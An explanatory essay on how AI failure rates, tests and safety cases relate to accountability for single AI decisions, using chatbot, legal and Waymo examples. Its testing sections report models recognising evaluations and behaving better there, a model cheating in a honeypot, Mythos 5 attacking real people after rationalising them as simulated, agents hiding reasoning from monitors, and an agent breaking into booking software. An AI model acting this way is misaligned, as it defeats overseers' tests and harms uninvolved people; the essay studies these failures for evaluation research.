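# Population-level safety evidence and accountability for single AI decisions

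## Two questions: how often a system fails, and whether one act was wrong

People judge the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two ways. Developers and regulators mostly look at the record over many uses, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or how many injuries a fleet of automated cars causes per million miles. Courts, complaints bodies and injured people mostly want to know whether a particular answer or crash was somebody's fault, who is responsible for it, and what it caused.

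Evidence about how often a system behaves in some way over many uses is *population-level evidence*. A claim about one act, such as whether it was faulty, why it happened or what harm it did, is a *case-level claim*. People often confuse the two in public argument. A company may answer a complaint by citing its excellent average, and a critic with one terrible transcript may conclude that the whole product is unsafe. Either inference might be sound in some circumstances, but neither follows automatically. Understanding why requires knowing where the averages come from and what it means to hold someone to account.

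### Where a failure rate comes from

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates a reply one fragment of text at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the reply is complete. The same question can therefore get different replies. For any given input, the model defines a probability distribution over possible replies, and the user sees one sample from it.

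In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how often a model fails by asking it the same question many times and calculating the share of outputs that show some bad behaviour, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas. Many questions had a small but non-zero probability of producing the behaviour, often below one in a hundred, even when the model refused to answer on most tries.

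Real use adds another layer of chance, because nobody knows in advance which questions people will ask. The mix of inputs and situations that a system meets, with their frequencies, is its *deployment distribution*. A *failure rate* averages over both layers. If D(x) is the share of use made up of input x, and q(x) is the probability that the reply to x is a failure, then

failure rate = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all inputs x.

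Suppose a medical chatbot gives 100 million answers, and one in a million is dangerous, meaning that a competent doctor or pharmacist would expect it to put the reader at risk of serious injury. Of these answers, 10 million are about combining medicines, where the chatbot fails 5.5 times per million, and 90 million are about other topics, where it fails 0.5 times per million. That makes 55 plus 45 dangerous answers, or 100 in all. If questions about combining medicines double to 20 million while the total stays at 100 million, the count becomes 110 plus 40, or 150. The failure rate has risen by half, although the chatbot hasn't changed. A failure rate describes a model in a particular setting, under a particular definition of failure, and means little unless both are given.

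The chance of at least one failure also depends on the number of uses. Jones and colleagues compute it by multiplying together each use's chance of going well and subtracting the product from one. For the medical chatbot, if the answers are independent, the chance that none of 100 million is dangerous is less than one in 10^43. A developer who knew the failure rate would know before launch that some people would get dangerous advice, but not which people.

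### Evaluations, safety cases and monitoring data

In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, so developers estimate it or argue about it using several kinds of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), roughly defines an *evaluation* as a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects, before or after release. Some evaluations are fixed sets of test questions. Others are *red-teaming*, in which people look for inputs that make a system misbehave. Red-teaming is good at showing that a failure exists but poor at showing how common it is, because red-teamers don't ask what ordinary users ask. Test sets are also small compared with actual use. Jones and colleagues put them at typically hundreds to thousands of questions, against billions of queries a day. A test of a thousand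 ordinary questions would find no dangerous answer from the medical chatbot 99.9% of the time, and working out what such a clean result can rule out is a separate statistical problem.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four components: the scope within which the case holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The developer normally writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide, treating the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics reply that good safety cases are so hard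 to write and review that the practice can create false assurance. A case's value also depends heavily on its objective. In one illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That objective is sensible for catastrophes, but the medical chatbot could meet it comfortably while giving all 100 of its dangerous answers.

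*Monitoring data* come from real use after release, and include logs, automated checks on outputs, user feedback and incident reports. Coming from real use is their great strength, but they are also patchy. Bengio and colleagues find that, for most risks, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited. Although monitoring often begins with individual complaints, it usually isn't a way of dealing with individual cases. In the reporting schemes that *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes, members of the public report specific experiences, and an administrator acts when a pattern appears across the reports. The developer might then go back to an earlier version of the model. A complaint that fits no pattern still adds to the data, but the person who made it may hear nothing more.

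### What accountability involves

Accountability is a relation to somebody who can demand answers, whom Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls a forum. A forum might be a court, a regulator, a manager or an electorate. It must be able to request information about an action, discuss it with whoever is responsible, and impose a sanction. Kun states that there is no accountability without a sanction. This relation involves several distinct burdens, which need not all fall on the same person.

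The lightest form of accountability is the duty to explain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls this duty *answerability* and distinguishes it from *blameworthiness*, which means being a fitting target of blame or resentment. An answerable person can avoid being blameworthy if they have a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the conduct wasn't faulty, for example because a chatbot's advice was the best available given what the user had typed. Someone with an excuse admits the fault but denies blame, for example because no reasonable amount of testing would have caught the wrong advice. Both kinds of explanation require records, so *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for applications built on language models, includes in accountability the preservation of a trail of how outputs came about and how people used them.

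*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses *liability* to mean the legal part of accountability, which covers the sanctions a court can impose. Liability doesn't always depend on blame, because under strict liability a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the choice between these rules as a core dispute over AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as booking or buying things, rather than only producing text.

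Accountability also includes a duty to repair, which *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) calls redressability, the availability of remedy and reparation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares just after their grandmother died, and it wrongly told them that travellers could claim the discount after flying. Rivers (2024), deciding the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, held that Moffatt was entitled to be in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, so the airline owed them the $650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

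Repair addresses past harm, but Kun holds that the real goal of accountability is to steer future behaviour. On this view, reward and punishment are only tools, and accountability may protect users through improvements over successive releases. Steering behaviour is a reasonable goal for a regulator, but it makes accountability largely a population-level matter, and someone already in hospital could fairly object that the next release won't help them.

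### Who can bear it

A chatbot cannot carry any of these burdens. It can generate text that reads like an explanation or an apology, but it has no money, and any penalty imposed on it falls on whoever runs it. Those who could carry them are the *developer*, who builds the model; the *deployer*, who uses it in a product or service; and the *user*, who gives it a task. "The AI's decision" is shorthand for an output that these people jointly made possible, even when none of them chose or foresaw it.

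Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has since barred a similar defense. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

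It can be hard to determine who must answer for a single AI decision. Axios reports an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. The developer hadn't asked for that, and apparently neither had the user. Someone still owes that customer an explanation, and ruling out the agent doesn't determine who should give it.

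### How strongly a claim must be shown

Courts act on claims proved to a set *standard of proof*. In ordinary civil cases, where one party wants compensation from another, the claim must be more likely than not to be true. LSU Law's *Standard of Proof* describes the American version as a majority, or 51%. Criminal courts require much stronger proof. In the United States, it must be beyond reasonable doubt, while judges in England and Wales tell jurors to convict only if they are sure. McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026) report survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean "absolutely certain". The same alleged act can fail one standard and meet the other. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of two killings, and a civil jury later held him liable for them, though the two juries did not hear identical evidence.

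A failure rate and a standard of proof such as "more likely than not" are both probabilities, but the first is a frequency over many answers and the second concerns how well the evidence supports a claim about one. An event that happens once in a million times can be easy to prove if there is a transcript. Once a court has decided, it treats the event as having happened or not, however probable it seemed. In *In re B (Children)*, a child protection case that reached Britain's House of Lords in 2008, Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses.

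Hoffmann accepted that general frequencies can matter. He said it is common sense to start by assuming that most parents do not abuse their children, but that other compelling evidence may swiftly dispel this assumption. By the same reasoning, a court might start by assuming that an answer from a very reliable chatbot was probably fine, then read the answer to check.

### One dangerous answer

In the medical chatbot example, one of the 100 people affected might be a woman with a sore back who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She tells the chatbot about the warfarin and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The chatbot replies that a week of ibuprofen is fine. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and six days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. She asks the developer to explain what happened, and the developer replies that the chatbot is safe in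 99.9999% of cases.

The developer is right that 99,999,900 of 100 million answers were not dangerous. The patient who says "It wronged me" may also be right, if "it" means whoever is responsible for the chatbot. The two claims are compatible because the developer's is about the proportion of answers that were not dangerous, and hers is about one of the few that were. The developer's figure even lends her some support, since it implies that about 100 people received a dangerous answer, but it can't show whether she is one of them. Her transcript doesn't refute the 99.9999% figure, because some bad answers are expected at that rate.

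To get further, she has to say what exactly she is claiming, and there are three claims she might make.

**The output was faulty.** Showing this requires the transcript and a standard to judge it by, such as published guidance on drug interactions. It isn't enough to show that the answer was dangerous. If she hadn't mentioned the warfarin, the same answer might have been a reasonable reply to her question, even though it would have harmed her stomach just as much. Whether a court would examine the answer itself or the design behind it depends on the kind of legal claim she brings.

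**The same output can have different causes.** The model may nearly always warn people in her position, and this was a rare failure. Her particular wording may trigger the bad answer nine times in ten, whoever uses it. The deployer may have connected the chatbot to an out-of-date drug leaflet, or the conversation may have grown so long that the software cut the mention of warfarin from the model's input. The transcript would be the same in each case, but different people could be responsible. Yet a claimant can sometimes win without establishing the cause. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision contains no failure rate, but Rivers still found a lack of reasonable care.

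**The output caused the harm.** She must show that she would not have taken the ibuprofen if properly warned, and that she would not have bled without it. Causation was fairly easy to show in Moffatt's case, since Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would pay full fare. It is harder in hers, because warfarin can cause bleeding by itself. Even if the answer was plainly faulty and its origin fully explained, it might have made no difference to what happened to her.

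## What tests and safety cases show about failure rates

A series of tests with no failures rules out high failure rates but not low ones. The lowest rate it can rule out depends mostly on the number of tests.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer takes n questions at random from those that people really put to the medical chatbot, and finds no dangerous answer. If the failure rate is p, each answer is safe with probability 1 − p, so all n are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier the developer must have been. Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would give so good a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject therefore solves

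(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without giving a dangerous answer could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If people used it 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The developer has no evidence that there will be that many, and there might be none, but the tests fall far short of proving that the chatbot is safe at that scale.

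Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a dangerous answer. A chatbot with a true failure rate of one in a million would give at least one dangerous answer in that many tests 95% of the time, and a chatbot ten times safer would still do so about a quarter of the time. Automated grading makes millions of tests practical for some behaviours, but probably not for answers that a pharmacist has to read.

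The calculation behind the bound starts from a failure rate and gives the probability of the test result. Concluding that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n also requires an opinion about the rate before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a bound of 3/(n + 1), which is practically the same. A developer whose last few models all failed once in 2,000 answers should be less than 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

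### What one failure changes

Now suppose that one of the n answers turns out to be dangerous. The bound is now the rate at which a result this good, meaning one failure or none, would occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

The solution is p ≈ 4.7/n. With 10,000 tests, the highest failure rate the developer can't reject rises from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 2,100.

| Number of tests | Failures per 100 million uses that remain possible, if the test found none | The same, if the test found one |
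|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 million | 300 | 470 |
| 100 million | 3 | 5 |

The number of tests matters far more than the single failure. When a record already contains many failures, one more barely changes the estimate. Suppose the medical chatbot's developer has reviewed 100 million answers and found 99 dangerous ones, and then the woman who took ibuprofen with her warfarin sends in her transcript. The same method puts the upper bound at 117 per 100 million before her complaint and 118 after it, a change of about 1%, even though the transcript is central to her case.

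A single failure sometimes matters for more than its effect on the count. It can refute a claim that something never happens, or that a safeguard makes it impossible. It can also lead engineers to a cause. If her transcript shows that the chatbot drops the start of long conversations, including the mention of warfarin, the developer learns that a whole class of answers is suspect, and the old estimate of the failure rate may no longer be reliable.

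### From a test result to a safety case

A safety case uses such figures to support a claim about safety. For the medical chatbot, the claim might be that fewer than 1 in 3,000 answers are dangerous in real use. The evidence would be 10,000 graded test answers, none of them dangerous. The argument would be the 3/n calculation, together with the four assumptions it depends on, which the test cannot establish.

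The test questions must resemble real use, with the same kinds of question in the same proportions. The trials must be independent, so that 10,000 questions really are 10,000 separate chances to fail. The graders must recognise a failure when they see one. And the model must behave the same way in a test as it does with a real user. Each assumption can fail while the test result stays perfectly clean, and the damage is easy to estimate:

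| What goes wrong | Highest failure rate still possible after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 3,300 |
| Graders miss half of all failures | 1 in 1,700 |
| One real question in 1,000 is of a kind that the test left out | 1 in 770 |
| The model recognises nine tests in ten, and always behaves well in those | 1 in 330 |
| The questions are 100 rewordings each of 100 originals, and rewordings pass or fail together | 1 in 33 |

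Extra testing cannot fix the problem in the third row. If the test leaves out one in every 1,000 real questions, the chatbot could fail on all of those questions, and a million more tests of the same sort would not rule that out. Even when all four assumptions hold, the result is an average over users who may face quite different risks.

Real safety cases make larger claims and rest on evidence that is harder to count. For example, the *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes eight main claims in its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. One is that severe, undetected misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". In four supporting subclaims, Anthropic argues that such misalignment is unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given its experience with training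 processes designed to be adversarial, somewhat unlikely to have come from the particular training it used, and unlikely given the results of its alignment assessment.

Several moderately good arguments can add up to a very good one, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If earlier models and the current one both looked well behaved because they could recognise a test, two of the four subclaims would fail together. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It also lists the chance that models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

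The words "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" are also hard to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra complains that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. A developer's claim that a failure rate is below 1 in 3,000 could be shown to be wrong, but it is much less clear what observation would show that undetected misalignment had been more than somewhat unlikely.

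### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

The 3/n bound treats every test as a pass or a fail, so it ignores how likely each answer was to go wrong. Two questions may both get safe answers even though one had a 1 in 50 chance of going wrong and the other a 1 in a billion chance. Jones and colleagues measure these chances directly and use them to forecast failures in much larger samples than the one they tested.

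Their method focuses on the worst questions and tracks how the highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as record floods, suggests that this rise should follow a regular pattern. If only one question in n has a probability above Q(n), then −log Q(n) should fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

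Suppose, for example, that the worst question in 100 produces a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will fall to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast is then a failure about once in 460 tries for the worst question in 10,000, and about once in 60 for the worst in 100,000. Someone who asked each of the original 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

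Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test sample. In their main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 questions meant to elicit instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate that without generating thousands of answers.

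The forecasts were useful but rough. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 questions were used to represent 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It was also more dangerous to rely on because it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that used only the highest scores.

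In a different test, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses use to adapt a model to a job. They forecast which ones would make the model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers might not match what a model does in open-ended work.

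The technique reduces the need for enormous test sets but keeps the other assumptions. Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and their "deployment" questions from the same source, so they did not study what happens when real users ask different kinds of questions. They also checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, because generating the true answer for billions of questions would cost too much. The forecast depends on the ten worst questions in the sample, so it may miss a dangerous kind of question that is too rare to appear there. Forecasting is still a good way to avoid false comfort from a test of 1,000 questions that finds no failures, but it would be a poor basis for promising that a failure will never happen.

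### Failures that testers miss

Graders can miss even very serious failures. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in those in August.

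Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which is decent evidence that it missed few. But four divided by 481 million is not a useful failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so provide little evidence of how often a model breaks into a real system when it can.

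### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release. It used to be fairly safe to assume that a model behaves the same in both, because a program that cannot tell them apart has no way to treat them differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has since found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. The figure comes from results that accompany AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain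 of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once testers told them that a monitor was watching.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, just as a person might wonder about the purpose of an odd exam question and still answer honestly. So the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the test results are worthless. Finding out how much they are worth would require comparing the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't.

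In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test environment that offers an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. A tester who ran Fable 5.2 only with that line would have understated its rate of cheating without the line by a factor of about five. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

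In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that internal awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can tell that the results need correcting, but not by how much.

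A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but it may also use the suspicion to excuse harmful actions. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

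Järviniemi and colleagues treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of alignment failures, and advise against discounting it on the grounds that the model thought nobody would get hurt. This seems right, because the real attack happened when the model drew the same sort of convenient conclusion in a situation where actual people could be hurt.

Monitoring after release may not make up for the weakness of the tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical study behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

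### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's case

Safety cases need sceptical readers, and Anthropic's have had several. The company's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and later ones.

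METR reviewed a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Its main disagreement with Anthropic was over how well the company's alignment assessment could detect any misalignment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

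*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well.

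An argument from limited capability is useful because, if a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it does not matter very much whether its good behaviour in tests was genuine. The argument still depends on an accurate measurement of what the model can do, and a model might underperform in capability tests as well. Each new generation of models is also more capable than the last, so each needs a new assessment. The argument covers only catastrophes, and a model too weak to cause one can still delete somebody's files or give a patient bad advice.

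The reviewers were much harsher about the case as proof that the models were aligned, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. This second criticism is serious because a reassuring result is good evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose that a safe model passes an assessment 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability that the model is safe at about 54%.

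Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the published report could not have made that correction.

The review also has limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers state that none of their conclusions changed before publication. An accountant would not accept those terms for an audit, but the reviewers' criticisms were still published.

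### A stronger case: Waymo's crash record

For a long time, it seemed that nobody could collect enough evidence on the safety of automated driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the rule of three to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse, a company's cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

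Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven nearly that first distance. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so there are enough of them to give a useful estimate. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have had 180. Chance alone would typically move a count of 180 by no more than about 26 either way, which would put the reduction between about 79% and 85%.

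Working out what "comparable" means is difficult. In a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from the reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and mileage from the areas where Waymo operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also adjusted for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, human drivers would look safer than they are, because Waymo has to report even minor collisions.

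This evidence avoids most of the problems with chatbot tests. It comes from cars carrying real passengers in real traffic, so there is no gap between the test and the use. An injury crash is hard to overlook, and a regulator requires the company to report it. Human drivers' crash records also provide a baseline for comparison, which few chatbot developers have for dangerous answers.

Critics still have reasonable objections. Waymo's own employees carried out the research. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that beats it may be worse than a careful person. The total also pools miles from many versions of the software, and the current version has driven only some of them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, has long argued that Waymo lacks the mileage to settle the question of deaths. The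 arithmetic supports him. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles, which is too few to show much about whether Waymo's cars are somewhat better or worse.

An injury rate also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses while children might have been crossing. Those miles would have counted as safe in the study unless a car had hit someone.

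## Why a rate for many does not fix the chance in one case

A system with a low overall failure rate can still fail much more often for a small group of users. Suppose a million people each have one conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. For 990,000 ordinary users, it gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations. The other 10,000 users are in a mental health crisis, and it gives them a dangerous reply in 9% of conversations. That makes 99 dangerous replies to ordinary users and 900 to users in crisis, or 999 in all, so the overall failure rate is about 0.1%.

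One of the 900 is a man who later comes to harm. His lawyer and the developer agree about all the data, but the developer puts the man's chance of getting a dangerous reply at 0.1% and the lawyer puts it at 9%.

### One man, many rates

A *reference class* is the group of cases whose frequency someone uses to estimate the chance in one case. The *reference class problem* is that any case belongs to many such groups, the groups have different frequencies, and the frequencies don't determine which group to use. The man is a chatbot user, a user in crisis, a person who writes at night, and a member of many other groups. More data wouldn't settle the dispute, because the developer and the lawyer each already have the exact rate for the group they chose.

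The lawyer's figure does seem better, because it takes into account that the man was in crisis and the developer's doesn't. A friend deciding whether to leave him alone with the chatbot should go by 9%, not 0.1%. But the developer can use the same reasoning to divide the users in crisis further. Suppose that 8,000 of them said outright that they were in crisis, and 1% of those got a dangerous reply, while 2,000 only hinted at it, and 41% of those did. That is 80 plus 820 dangerous replies, the same 900 as before. The 9% figure would then overstate the man's risk ninefold if he said outright that he was in crisis, and understate it by a factor of more than four if he only hinted.

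Classes can also overlap without one containing the other. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, but Republicans usually aren't. Similarly, the man in crisis may have switched on a cautious mode whose users get a dangerous reply only once in 50,000 conversations. If hardly anyone in crisis has switched it on, nobody has good data on people in crisis who use the mode, and there is no general rule for combining the rate for people in crisis with the rate for users of the mode.

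Using everything known about the man to choose his group could well leave him alone in it. Twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to sort users into more than a million groups, about one for each user. In a group of one, his failure rate would be 100% because the only conversation went wrong, so the rate would just repeat what happened to him. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that a reference class with a single member is inconsistent, because it has lost the generality that made it useful.

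### Whether there is a true risk underneath

The statistician Philip Dawid doubts that the man had one real risk, which all these figures approximate. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Sam's life insurer could find people who match him in age, sex, smoking and so on, and count how many of them died within a year. Dawid calls the result an "individualized risk" and thinks it can be extremely helpful, but it depends on which facts the insurer chooses to match. He sees no clear reason why the figure should converge on one value as the insurer matches Sam on more facts, and evidence would be hard to collect, because fewer and fewer people match until only Sam is left.

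Repeating a case doesn't fix its chance either. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, the share of other students who fail statistics, or the share of attempts he would fail if he could retake the exam indefinitely. These shares will usually differ. Even the last is an odd measure of his risk today, because each failure might damage his confidence and make the next more likely. Earlier attempts don't affect a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, so a developer can rerun the exact input and count the failures.

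Some philosophers hope to avoid the reference class problem by defining probability as a degree of belief, or as a physical tendency in the thing itself, instead of a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of these interpretations have the same problem. Someone who is 9% confident that the chatbot would fail this man needs a reason for choosing 9% over 0.1%, and the reason will normally be a frequency in some class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise holds that the real difficulty is working out which objective facts should constrain such beliefs.

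Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional. A dangerous reply has one probability given that the user is in crisis and another given that he only hinted at it, but it has no unconditional probability. Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which figure to rely on, even though his proposal looks like a good way to stop arguing about which one is true.

### Choosing a class in court

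A court that uses statistics about a group to judge one person has to choose which group to use. In 1991 officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin, and his sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. The prosecution offered statistics on the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport in the same period. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), stress how hard it is to show that this was the right group. The prosecution could also have used smugglers of every nationality, or people who had made eight trips, and might have reached a different amount. An appeals court rejected the estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi.

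Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, is more optimistic. He describes a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant prefers a comparison with smokers. Cheng argues that choosing between these classes is the same task as choosing between statistical models. A class that is too broad leaves out useful information, while one that is too narrow makes random noise look like a real pattern. Statisticians already have criteria for balancing these two errors.

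One common criterion, Akaike's, scores each model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of separate rates in the model and L is the probability of the observed results if the best-fitting rates are correct. Lower scores are better, so an extra class helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the 2 points its rate adds. Suppose the developer tests 10,000 conversations and finds one failure among 9,900 ordinary users and nine among 100 users in crisis. Five of those nine users happened to write in an even-numbered minute.

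| How the model divides users | Number of rates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 160 |
| Ordinary users and users in crisis | 2 | 85 |
| The same, but with users in crisis split evenly between even and odd minutes | 3 | 87 |

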